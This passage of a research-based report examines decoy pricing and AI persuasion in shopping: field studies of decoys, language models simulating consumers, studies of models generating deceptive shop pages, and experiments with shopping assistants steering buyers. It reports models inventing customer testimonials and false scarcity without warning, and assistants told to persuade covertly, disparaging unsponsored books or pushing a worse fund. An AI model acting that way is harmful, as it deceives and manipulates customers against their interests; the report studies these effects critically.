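There is better evidence on decoys designed without a language model. Rafai and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2019 on a flight comparison website. The site highlighted the cheapest flight and the fastest flight at the top of its results. One version also highlighted a third flight, the decoy, which was worse than one of these two but not the other. For example, a decoy for the fastest flight cost more and took longer than the fastest flight, but was quicker than the cheapest.

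The decoy made no detectable difference in 146,851 search sessions by about 44,000 users. The share of users who selected at least one flight was 16.9% in one version and 17.3% in the other, a gap that chance easily explains. The paper's text and table disagree about which figure belongs to which version. About 2% of users chose the flight that dominated the decoy, and about 2% chose its highlighted rival. Rafai and colleagues calculated that these similar shares were about 39 times as probable if decoys did nothing as under the range of effects they considered plausible.

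Rafai and colleagues also split the sessions by the number of flights listed, the price, the device and how similar the two main flights were, and found no effect in any of these groups. They found an effect only for trips more than four weeks away, where 2.3% chose the promoted flight and 1.7% its rival. With so many comparisons, one or two will look significant by chance, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

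Plan D may still work for the phone company despite this result. The decoy flights were already in the full list, which averaged 38 flights, and the experiment only moved one to the top. The website couldn't change a flight's price or duration, whereas a phone company can choose both of D's numbers. Rafai and colleagues suggest that decoys may suit sellers who can create or alter products better than marketplaces that only arrange them. They measured clicks through to sellers, not bookings.

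A small effect does appear in supermarket data. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases made by customers of a British grocery chain over three months. It used 20 pairs of popular wines that sold about equally well, each with one cheaper wine and one rated higher on Vivino, a wine review app. It tested whether people bought more of one wine in a pair when that wine was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines on sale.

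Choices did shift, but only by around 1%. Devine and colleagues' estimates are in the same units as the 0.5 in the phone example, so they can be compared directly. Surrounding a wine with inferior ones added 0.08 if it was the cheaper of the pair and 0.04 if it was the more expensive. Sellers usually want to promote the more expensive product, where the effect was half as large.

With 0.04 in place of 0.5, plan B would get 39.9% of buyers, compared with 40.1% before the company added D. The decoy would take about as many customers from B as it brought to it. Revenue would rise to €12.59 per buyer, but most of the increase would come from people who bought D.

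Devine and colleagues calculate that a 1 to 2% shift toward more expensive wines could be worth about £19,000 over the three months for the choices they analysed. The effect was much weaker among customers who bought wine often, possibly because they already knew what they liked.

The wine estimates could be too high or too low. Nobody randomised which wines each store stocked, so stores with different selections may also have had different customers. Devine and colleagues also had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred it from what people bought in the same store on the same day. This left out any wine so bad that nobody bought it, even though such a wine would have been the purest decoy.

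### Buyers who see through the decoy

A decoy can shift buyers between products and also change what they think of the seller. Jonathan Bogard and colleagues examined this second effect in seven experiments with more than 3,000 people, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Common Marketing Nudge Can Foster Consumer Distrust*.

In one experiment, about 500 people imagined moving to a new town and getting an offer from the local internet provider, then rated their distrust of the company from 1 to 11. Distrust averaged 4.46 with two sensible plans and 6.22 with a decoy added. It averaged 4.17 among participants whose third plan cost more but was also faster. The extra distrust evidently came from seeing a plan that made no sense unless the company had a hidden motive, not from having more plans to choose from.

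In another experiment, people chose between two investment firms, one of which had a decoy among its services. Only 26% chose the firm with the decoy. In a later version 37% did, and this rose to 47% when participants read that both firms had a trust rating of 4.8 out of 5.

Losing customers at these rates can cancel the gain from a decoy. In the phone example, D raises revenue per buyer from €12.41 to €13.24, so total revenue falls if more than about 6% of buyers go elsewhere. Even a company with an excellent reputation, whose share drops from 50% to 47%, would lose 6% of its buyers and gain almost nothing. A company whose share drops to 26% would lose nearly half its buyers. With the smaller effect from the wine data, losing 1.5% of buyers would cancel the gain.

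The investment experiment probably makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Participants saw two similar firms side by side, which made the odd option stand out, and they didn't have to invest their own savings. On the flight website, users were about as likely to select a flight with the decoy as without it. But those users had little reason to suspect a trick, because the site listed other companies' flights. Customers have more reason to suspect one when a phone company charges more for 90 GB than for 100 GB, because the company obviously set both prices itself.

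### Where decoys stand a chance

Researchers have argued for years about how far the attraction effect extends beyond the laboratory. In 2014, Frederick and colleagues and, separately, Yang and Lynn found it mainly when they described options with numbers, and much less with pictures or verbal descriptions. Huber's team and others replied that these studies had their own limitations. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects from more than 40 years of marketing research. The tests had become more realistic, but their realism was still low overall, mainly because few involved real costs for participants. Lang still considers the attraction effect one of the two best supported, along with the compromise effect, in which people shift toward the middle option when a more extreme one is added.

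The findings are consistent with each other if decoys work only under fairly narrow conditions. Buyers have to notice that the target beats the decoy, which is easiest when there are few options and few numbers to compare. Phone plans, broadband and cloud storage meet this condition better than hotels or furniture. Buyers also need to be undecided. If nine in ten already prefer plan A, a decoy for B is unlikely to change many choices, and a customer who knows she uses 20 GB a month doesn't need D to decide. Laboratory studies support this second condition, although the flight data showed no clear pattern between similar and dissimilar options.

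The decoy must also be placed well, because the effect doesn't simply grow as the decoy gets worse, and a badly placed one may do nothing. Buyers who conclude that the seller is trying to manipulate them may leave. The first condition makes this harder to avoid, because the decoy only works if buyers can easily see that it is worse.

Rafai and colleagues cite research in which the decoy effect was stronger among younger people, people with lower literacy or cognitive ability, and people who rely on intuition. A system that tailors decoys to whoever responds most could therefore target the customers least able to protect themselves, even if nobody instructed it to.

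### Testing decoys on simulated consumers

A seller who can't tell in advance whether plan D will work could test it on a few thousand simulated consumers, cheaply and without disturbing real customers. But language models show decoy effects of their own, which may bear little relation to those of the seller's customers.

In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues measured how much more often language models chose a target option when a decoy was present, using choices among frying pans, phones, cars and properties. With a decoy, GPT-4 chose a more expensive target 38 percentage points more often, but a cheaper target only 5 points more often, which was not statistically significant. Among British wine buyers, the effect was far smaller, and decoys increased choices of the cheaper target more than the more expensive one.

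Plan B is a more expensive target. A seller who tested D on that version of GPT-4 and believed the 38-point effect would expect B's share to reach 78% and revenue to approach €15 per buyer. In this case, the model's error makes the design the seller hoped to use look better than it is.

Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy. When an even more expensive decoy was added, it sometimes chose the decoy instead, so the target lost 18 points. An early version of GPT-3 almost always picked the last option. More recently, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that smaller models favoured the first option regardless of its content. A seller who uses such a model and always lists B first will get a high forecast for B with or without D. Showing the options in every possible order, as Itzhak and colleagues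 did, reveals this bias.

Models can also roughly reproduce the pattern of an effect seen in people. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates, and adding a decoy generally made them choose the candidate that dominated it more often. The size of the effect depended on the decoy's position, as it does with people. The models in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) chose a premium product more often when the prompt emphasised pleasure than when it emphasised usefulness, as people do.

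For a decision about plan D, however, the size of the effect matters as much as its direction, and the models are weakest on size. In the same 2026 paper, describing a purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one raised the choice of premium products by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by only 36%, although similar changes have substantial effects on people.

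The errors don't all run in one direction. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models and found that ratings, prices and nudges often influenced them three to ten times as much as they influenced people. In *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), GPT-4o valued travel time about as highly as American travellers do, but the elasticities of that value were lower than people's. A seller therefore can't correct a simulation by dividing every forecast by the same number. A model that matches people's average choices may also be wrong about how those choices change, which is what a decoy test is supposed to measure.

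The most detailed comparison with individual people comes from Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. They had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make one of six decisions. Three decisions tested framing and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current option. None involved a decoy. They then gave language models a participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the decision, and asked the models to predict the participant's choice.

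GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged from 48% on a choice of restaurant to 76% on an investment decision. For a choice between two college jobs, it was 53%, barely better than chance.

GPT-4.1 was somewhat better at predicting whether a group would show a bias at all. Pilli and Nallur tested each of the six decisions after a simple and after a demanding conversation, which gave 12 cases, and people showed a clear bias in six. GPT-4.1 got nine of the 12 right. In the other three, it showed a bias where people had none. It also exaggerated the size of effects. For example, some participants read about the environmental benefits of public transport before choosing whether to take it or drive. On a scale from 0 to about 3.1, where the maximum means that everyone switches, this information moved people by 0.23 after a simple conversation and GPT-4.1 by 2.22.

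The model did worse when told to behave like a person full of biases. It showed a bias in 11 of the 12 cases and was right in only seven. GPT-5, a newer model, was right in only four cases with a minimal prompt.

Pilli and Nallur also replaced what participants had written in the conversations with random text, and GPT-4.1's predictions were almost as accurate as before. Removing the demographic details made little difference to how well the model reproduced the group's biases. It seems to have relied mainly on the question and the structure of the conversation, and hardly at all on information about the person. If the same is true of decoys, a seller could give a model detailed customer profiles and get forecasts that barely depend on them. The offset study suggests that profiles can help, but the researchers had to survey real people to establish this.

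## Deceptive elements in shop pages written by models

Models also add deceptive elements that nobody requested, so a seller may not know that a page contains them. Two studies have measured how often this happens. In one, people built pages for an invented shoe shop. In the other, researchers had models generate more than a thousand pieces of shop pages.

### A shoe shop that wants more sales

For *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2025), Krauß, McGill and colleagues asked 20 people to build a web page with GPT-4o, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Half made a catalogue that showed the company's own sneaker, "The Schu", next to other brands. The other half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Everyone then prompted the model two more times, asking it to increase sales of The Schu or newsletter sign-ups.

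These requests had to be neutral, such as saying that the company needed more people to buy its product. Krauß and colleagues excluded anyone who mentioned a specific part of the page, such as a button, who told the model to enlarge or highlight something, or who used words like "force". They also dropped incomplete and copied work, which left 20 of 50 submissions. In all 20, the methods used to meet the request therefore came from the model.

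Fourteen of the 20 first drafts had no deceptive elements, and the other six had mild ones, such as listing The Schu first. After the two requests for better results, every page had at least one, with an average of 5 per page and a maximum of 9. Catalogues averaged 6 and checkouts 3.

Discounts were the most common element, with 18 instances, followed by visual emphasis on the favoured option (17), customer testimonials (11) and limited-time offers (11). There were also seven claims that stock was low and two countdown timers. One of the worst pages combined invented reviews, low-stock messages and a comparison table that gave an exact price for The Schu but only a vague range for its rivals. In one reply, the model listed urgency, scarcity and customer reviews among the "psychological triggers" it was using.

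The counts include four patterns that Krauß and colleagues added to the classification by Gray and colleagues, and they concede that these are arguable. One is listing the favoured product first, although some product has to come first. Another is offering a discount, which is deceptive only if the shop doesn't honour it or has inflated the original price. Without the four additions, the average falls from 5 to about 3.5.

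The reviews are harder to defend. The Schu doesn't exist and has no customers, so the model made up every testimonial, although OpenAI's own usage policy prohibited fake reviews. The model almost never labelled them as placeholders, which weakens the argument that any competent developer would replace them before the shop opened. Sixteen of the 20 conversations contained no caution. In another, the model advised adjusting the reviews to match real feedback "if available", and in yet another it proposed loyalty points, "even if imaginary for now". The model came close to a warning in only one reply, where it said that a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling, but the reason it gave was to avoid negative reactions.

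Warnings were missing, and most participants didn't raise concerns themselves. Seventeen were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. When Krauß and colleagues asked directly about morality, nine gave a positive rating and five a neutral one. Only four voiced a specific concern, about fake reviews, needless urgency or flashing offers that made the newsletter hard to decline. One participant rated the page positively while remarking that it contained invented reviews. Yet 17 thought that whoever wrote the prompts should be responsible for the consequences.

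The participants knew the shop was fictitious, so they may have cared less than they would about a real one. But they were better qualified than many shop owners. Seventeen rated themselves competent or better at web development, although 15 knew little about deceptive design. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) points out that people who can't code may rely heavily on a model's output, which leaves them more exposed to its flaws. A shop owner who can't read the code would probably not notice that a stock counter isn't connected to the actual stock.

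Krauß and colleagues also tried the prompts from five of the conversations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Claude's final pages had 22 deceptive elements in total and Gemini's had 5, compared with 30 in GPT-4o's. Claude gave the only explicit warning. After adding what it called aggressive tactics, it told the user to consider the law, ethics and long-term effects.

heise online's *Generated online stores* reported that the models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat particularly often. Five conversations are too few to support a ranking, and the choice of conversations affects the result. Three of the five were among those in which GPT-4o had produced the most deceptive elements, so its total was bound to be high. In the two where GPT-4o had produced the fewest, Claude's pages had six elements and GPT-4o's had five. Gemini's low total is also misleading, because it sometimes proposed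 changes without making them.

### A thousand pieces of shop pages

Chen and colleagues tested many more designs, without human participants. They asked four models for 15 common components of a web shop, such as a shopping cart or a cancellation page, and generated each one six times under three system prompts. One prompt set no goals, another listed the nine business goals, and the third listed seven usability goals, such as giving users clear feedback and making functions easy to see.

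Of the 1,080 components, 55.8% had at least one deceptive element and 30.6% had two or more. The system prompt made a clear difference.

| Goals in the system prompt | Components with a deceptive element | Total deceptive elements |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 46.7% | 263 |
| None | 52.5% | 294 |
| Business | 68.3% | 504 |

Each row covers 360 components. Business goals raised the share of components with deceptive elements by about 16 percentage points and the number of deceptive elements by 71%, so the affected components also had more of them on average. With usability goals, the share was about 6 percentage points lower, but this difference could be due to chance.

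The type of component mattered even more. All 72 deal banners had a deceptive element, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms and 81.9% each of cancellation pages and account-creation forms. The rate was only 6.9% for order tracking and 5.6% for search panels. Reviewers can use these rates to decide which components to check first. The overall figure is somewhat arbitrary, since a different choice of 15 components would have given a different average.

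DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. Only DeepSeek's differences from Grok and Gemini were statistically significant. Switching from the worst model to the best would lower a seller's rate by 14 points, slightly less than the 16 points from deleting the business goals from the system prompt.

Shoppers see whole pages, so the rate per component understates how often they would encounter a deceptive element. If each component independently had a 52.5% chance of containing one, about 98% of pages with five components would have at least one.

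### Red buttons and missing notices

These percentages depend on what the coders counted. Colour was the most common device, accounting for 226 of the 1,061 deceptive elements. The coders counted a bright red or green button if its purpose was to stir emotion and prompt a click. Another 114 elements involved missing information, often a form that collected an email address without a privacy notice. About two thirds of the membership forms and half of the account-creation forms had this fault.

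Many buyers would not consider a red button deceptive. The missing notices are more serious, but the coders looked at components in isolation, and a real shop might link to its privacy policy at the bottom of every page.

The coders couldn't always tell from a component's appearance whether it was deceptive. After labelling the first 30, Chen and colleagues therefore asked the models three questions about each design: how it looked and why, what made it appear, and what users could do with it. Agreement between coders eventually reached 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good agreement, but it shows only that the coders applied their rules consistently.

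Relying on the models' explanations complicates the comparison between system prompts, because a model writes its explanation under the same instructions as the component. A model instructed to maximise revenue is more likely to explain a red button as a way to boost sales, and the coders are then more likely to count the button as deceptive. With no business goals, the model might explain the same button as a match for the brand's colours. Interface interference, the strategy that includes colour, accounted for 175 of the 210 extra elements under business goals, so some of the increase may come from the explanations rather than the components. Coders could measure how much by judging only the finished designs, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

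Models' explanations of their designs can also describe features that the designs lack. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI design tools' descriptions of 120 interfaces with the interfaces themselves. About 25% of the stated design reasons had no counterpart in the interface, rising to 34% in tasks about how the interface behaves. This matters most for forced action. Chen and colleagues coded 109 cases of forced registration or sign-in, partly because a model had written that the window would open after some time on the site, and neither the description nor the design gave a way to close it. The components contained no JavaScript, the code that makes a page react to its user, so the timed opening existed only in the description. A developer who built the working version might add a close button.

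Other features of the study would make the count too low. Countdowns and pop-ups can't work without JavaScript. A single component also leaves little room for testimonials, which Chen and colleagues didn't find but which were common on the complete pages in the shoe-shop study.

Neither study observed any buyers, and the coffee and hotel experiments, which did measure choices, had no deceptive pages. The 55.8% is best read as the share of components that a trained designer would want to check. It does not measure how many customers would be misled or how much they would lose.

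### Are human designers any better?

A seller might reasonably ask why it matters that models use these tricks if existing shops are already full of them. The usual comparison is with *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), which examined 11,286 English-language shopping sites. The researchers' software visited about 53,000 product pages, tried to put each product in the cart and continued to the checkout, recording the text along the way. It then sorted the text into about 10,000 groups of similar phrases, which the researchers searched for deceptive designs.

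"Dark Patterns at Scale" reports 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, or 11.1% of the sites crawled. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other customers were doing (313). Not all of these were false, so the researchers revisited the sites with timers every four hours for five days. In 157 cases, the timer restarted with the same offer, or the offer was still available after the timer ran out.

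The 11.1% and 55.8% figures don't show that models are five times as bad, because the first is a share of sites and the second is a share of components. Mathur and colleagues also describe their figure as a lower bound, since they searched only text and mostly missed tricks that rely on colour or layout. Their software often failed to reach the checkout as well, succeeding on 66 of 100 product pages in a test.

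Chen and colleagues avoid this mistake and compare only the mix of strategies.

| Strategy | Elements in the models' components | Share in the models' components | Share on the shopping sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | 671 | 63% | 6% |
| Forced action | 167 | 16% | Under 1% |
| Social engineering | 149 | 14% | 91% |
| Obstruction | 37 | 3% | 2% |
| Sneaking | 37 | 3% | 1% |

The results suggest that models rely more than human designers on visual presentation and forced steps. But a text search will find few visual tricks, whether a model or a person designed the page. Excluding interface interference makes the comparison fairer, and a large gap remains. Social engineering then makes up 38% of the models' deceptive elements and 96% of those on the shopping sites.

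The format of the test probably explains much of the remaining difference. When GPT-4o wrote complete, working pages for the shoe shop, more than half of the deceptive elements were social engineering, mainly discounts, testimonials and limited-time offers. This made the pages much closer to those of an ordinary pushy web shop. There is little evidence here that models have a deceptive style of their own, and none on whether they deceive more often than human designers. Comparing how often they deceive would require giving models and designers the same brief and having the same coders judge the results.

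### Asking the model to behave better

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tested whether a different system prompt could reduce the problem. They tried three new sets of instructions on two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using six of the component types. The shortest was one sentence telling the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. Another listed six things the design must not do, such as hiding important information. The longest gave 12 rules based on human values, including privacy, informed consent, autonomy and helping users feel calm and in control.

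The table compares these with the matching components from the first study. Each row covers 72 components, and the last three columns count individual elements.

| Added to the system prompt | Components with a deceptive element | Interface interference | Forced action | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 43 | 15 | 11 |
| Usability goals | 56.9% | 48 | 11 | 10 |
| One sentence against deception | 48.6% | 37 | 7 | 11 |
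| Six prohibitions | 45.8% | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Twelve human values | 38.9% | 26 | 6 | 11 |

The human-values prompt did best, with a drop of 15 points, but the differences between the five conditions were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 15-point drop, Chen and colleagues would have needed about 165 components per prompt, more than twice as many as they had.

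Nearly all of the improvement came from Gemini. With the human-values prompt, 11 of its 36 components had a deceptive element, down from 22. DeepSeek had 17 such components both with and without the prompt. Gemini's drop is the largest of several comparisons, so luck may have inflated it. A seller who wants to use this prompt should test it on the model that will build the shop.

The prompt seems to have worked partly because its rules cover what the coders counted most often. Chen and colleagues found that the rule about calm led to neutral colours and less cluttered layouts, and they think the privacy rule encouraged the models to explain how they would use personal data. But social engineering hardly changed, with 10 to 12 cases under every prompt. If that holds up in a larger test, a seller who adopted the 12 rules could get a calmer-looking shop with the same urgent messages and appeals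 to fear of loss.

Chen and colleagues also didn't test the most realistic combination. They tested the human values without the business goals, but a real shop would want to give the model both. Their results therefore don't show which would have more effect when "maximise conversion rate" and "support users' autonomy" appear in the same prompt.

### Why models do this unasked

The most obvious explanation is imitation. Lin (2026), in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, argues that models learn from a web already full of deceptive designs and may therefore treat them as the standard solution. Mathur and colleagues' crawl gives this some support. Deceptive designs were more common on more popular sites, which other designers are more likely to copy. The crawl also found 22 outside companies that supplied such designs ready-made. Eight of the 17 sites with demonstrably false stock figures got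 them from other companies' scripts, including popular add-ons for the shop platform Shopify. Code that thousands of shops have installed is likely to appear in training data, though neither study of generated pages examined what the models were trained on.

In the shoe-shop study, the model first wrote 14 pages without deceptive elements and added them only when someone asked for better results. Its training was the same throughout, so imitation alone doesn't explain the clean first drafts, and the request for sales evidently mattered.

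Such a request sets a goal without saying how to reach it. A human consultant might suggest better shoes, faster delivery or a price cut, but a model asked to revise a page can change only the page. The shop also had no sales history, reviews or stock records for the model to use. Under those conditions, the quickest way to make a page more persuasive is to make something up. Much the same happened in the coffee study, where a model was told to report what other customers did but had no data about them. Supplying real reviews and stock levels would remove one reason to invent them, but nobody has yet tested how much this helps.

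In Chen and colleagues' baseline, more than half of the components had a deceptive element even though the prompt set no goals, which seems to contradict this account. Part of the difference must come from their broader coding of colours and missing notices. The components also imply goals, since a model hardly needs a system prompt to infer that a deal banner is meant to sell.

Usability goals can lead to the same designs as sales goals. Chen and colleagues saw models respond to the demand for high visibility by putting bright gradients on sale banners, and a model can easily meet the goal of efficient task execution with a single large button for the option the shop prefers. This may be why the usability goals helped so little.

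They also suggest that models built for complex reasoning may be better at devising deceptive designs, because Grok and Gemini had the highest rates. This explanation is the weakest, since it rests on four models that differ in many other ways, and GPT-4.1's rate was not significantly lower than Grok's or Gemini's.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models tested in both studies, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest. Current models may warn more often or refuse to invent reviews. They are also better at building complete, working shops, which gives them more opportunities to add timers and pop-ups.

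Imteyaz and colleagues tested more recent tools in 2026, though not for deception. Their prompts described users' needs but did not state the design principles those needs implied. Four of the five tools implemented at most 6% of the principles for how an interface should behave. This suggests a tool may still leave out something a buyer needs, such as a way to undo a choice, unless the prompt asks for it.

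Lin has proposed an audit of current design tools but hasn't reported results. It would cover 600 designs made with three kinds of tool, using prompts that range from neutral to openly manipulative. Simple counts give equal weight to a red button and a hidden subscription, so Lin would use a severity index that gives each deceptive element 1, 3 or 5 points according to the harm it could do, then adds up the points. Two free trials that turn into paid subscriptions without warning would score 10 points, the same as ten buttons that shame people for declining.

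The index's weights need more work because Lin puts interface interference in the 3-point group and mild social engineering in the 1-point group, so a garish button could score higher than a false claim that stock is running out. Sellers, or anyone else, can test a current model before the index is finished by using the prompts and coding handbook that Chen and colleagues have published. They can run the prompts with and without the shop's own sales goals.

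## Shopping assistants that steer buyers

Unlike a fixed shop page, a shopping assistant can put together a new set of options for each customer during the conversation. Several experiments have measured how much an assistant can influence buyers this way. In most of them, the researchers wrote the sales instructions themselves, so the results show what a seller could achieve, not how often shops steer buyers this way.

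### From a request to a shortlist

When a reader asks a bookshop's assistant for something light to read on a long flight, the assistant first turns her request into a search. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the main experiment on this subject. Software had converted the title, author, genre and description of each of the catalogue's 5,495 books into a list of numbers. It converted the search text in the same way and returned the five books whose numbers were closest. Shoppers could choose only from those five unless they asked for more.

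The assistant then determines which book comes first and how much to write about each. This is framing, as in the static product texts described earlier, except that the model can now use what the reader has told it. If she mentions a detective series she enjoyed, the model can present almost any of the five books as the natural next one to read.

A shopping assistant can ask a customer questions and answer her objections, which a banner ad or a ranked list can't do. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented chat about a bag. The assistant asks whether the customer carries a laptop, and when she says she does, it suggests a matching sleeve. She declines, so it offers a discount on the pair. When she is still unsure, it mentions good reviews and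 a limited-time offer, and she buys the bag and the sleeve.

A seller can intervene at any of these steps by giving the model a few lines of instructions in plain language. Researchers did not retrain a model in any of the experiments below. The mildest instruction was to show sponsored products first and describe them neutrally. Others told the model to prioritize certain airlines, persuade people to take a sponsored product, steer them toward more expensive items within their budget, or work a brand into an answer. In one version, Salvi and colleagues also told the model to hide what it was doing.

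### Five ways to sell an e-book

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each picked one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of real titles priced between $2.99 and $10. The software chose a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b.

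| Condition | What participants saw | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Search results with unlabelled sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | An assistant that showed the sponsored book first but described it neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | The same display, with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | As above, plus a warning at the start and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
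| Concealed persuasion | A model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random in this shop would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Shoppers did not pick sponsored books clearly more often than that when the search page listed them first, and replacing the search page with a chat did not clearly increase the rate.

Customers took sponsored books more often because the models were instructed to persuade them. The best comparison is between active persuasion and chat placement, because both used the same display and the same five-book shortlists. Persuasion raised the share of customers who took a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Huber and colleagues' decoys added 9 points. The effect of persuasion was similar for all five models, but with only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could have detected only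 large differences between them.

Concealment weakened the sales pitch. A seller who used it would have kept about 40% of the 34-point gain. The models toned down their language to avoid notice, which probably explains most of the loss.

Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named products that were sponsored, and people who noticed no bias scored zero. Under active persuasion, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the time. With concealment, 14.6% noticed any bias.

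### Labels that changed little

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that a warning and labels would protect people. With both in place, the share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so a modest benefit is possible. Even with a 12-point drop, labelled persuasion would still have led far more people to choose a sponsored book than placing the book first and describing it neutrally. The researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, so the comparison between them is a little less secure than the others.

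One reason may be that the models praised the sponsored books and neglected the others almost exactly as they had without the labels. Sometimes they even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A reader could see which book had a sponsor, but not that the assistant had made the other four sound less appealing.

The detection score of 35.1% is hard to interpret because people who read a warning and saw the labels may not think of open promotion as bias, and may therefore answer that they noticed none. Some of the people who scored zero had probably read the labels.

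### Talking down the alternatives

Salvi and colleagues also studied how the models sold books. They defined 11 tactics, six that promote a book and five that disparage one, and had three newer language models identify the tactics in each description. They counted a tactic only if all three models agreed.

When the models actively persuaded readers, they used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book, 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often, and made claims about a book's reception that the catalogue couldn't confirm 43 points more often. Plainly false praise was rare, at 3 points.

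The unsponsored books got caveats and warnings 55 percentage points more often than the sponsored ones, and flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. For example, an assistant might call a sponsored thriller impossible to put down and explain in two more sentences why it suits the reader, then warn that one unsponsored thriller starts slowly and describe another only as "a crime novel". Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

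Playing down the unsponsored books predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praising the sponsored ones. When a model added caveats only to the unsponsored books, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored one than when it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points when only the unsponsored books got flat descriptions, and 12 points when only the sponsored books got personal recommendations. Superlatives had no significant association with readers' choices.

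These figures are correlations, because Salvi and colleagues randomised the instructions but each model chose its own tactics during the conversation. A reader who says she is open to anything gives the model more room to dismiss four books than one who asks for a particular author, and she may also be easier to persuade. Caveats would then correlate with success even if they had no effect.

The result for superlatives is also hard to interpret because almost every sponsored book got them, which left hardly any conversations without them for comparison. Praise may matter a great deal and still show no association here. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the tactics themselves, for example by letting one assistant only praise and another only add caveats.

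### A fund that is always worse

The book experiment shows that an assistant can redirect people, but it can't show much harm. A reader who took a sponsored book may have lost nothing, because tastes in books differ and the sponsored books, which the software picked at random, were on average as good and as cheap as the rest.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by giving participants a choice with a right answer. Participants decided how much of a fixed income to put into a virtual index fund each period, then picked one of two providers. Both funds followed the same index and differed only in their fees. One provider charged less for each purchase, while the other took a smaller percentage at the end.

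This looks like a trade-off, but for any given investment one provider is better whatever the market does. An investor who pays in *x* each period, with a purchase fee *β* and a final fee of *α*, ends up with

(*x* − *β*) × (1 − *α*) × market growth

where market growth is the same for both funds. Suppose provider A charges €1 per purchase and 4% at the end, and provider B charges €4 per purchase and 1% at the end. The table shows what remains of each payment after fees, before any market gains or losses.

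| Payment each period | Left with A | Left with B |
|---|---|---|
| €50 | €47.04 | €45.54 |
| €100 | €95.04 | €95.04 |
| €200 | €191.04 | €194.04 |

A is better for someone investing €50, and B for someone investing €200. If the index doubles or halves, both amounts in each row double or halve with it, so their order never changes. The worse provider is therefore dominated, meaning it leaves the investor with less in every possible market. A decoy works only if buyers can see that it is worse. Here each provider has one lower fee, so an investor has to calculate which is worse.

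A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the providers, selected at random. Compared with no advice, the share of participants choosing the better provider was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted it and 29.3 points lower when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Personal preference can't explain the drop, because the worse provider would leave every investor with less money.

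The same figures show that steering can also help. If a seller promoted each provider half the time, the two effects would nearly cancel, with a net loss of about 3 points. But a seller free to choose will promote whichever product earns it the most, and with fees this is usually the most expensive one for the customer.

In another version, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot as the bank's own and disclosed that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. This made no detectable difference. As with the labels in the bookshop, people learned about a motive but still could not check the advice.

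Human advisers on commission also moved choices, but less than the bank's chatbot, which beat them by 9.9 points when promoting the better provider and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants. In an additional test, people who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot but still moved choices less. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute the chatbot's advantage to better arguments, based on a persuasiveness score from GPT-5 mini. The same model gave the advice, so it may well give higher scores to its own style.

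### Spending more on a T-shirt

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) measured what 265 people actually spent when they had €15 to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and could keep the rest. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items within the budget.

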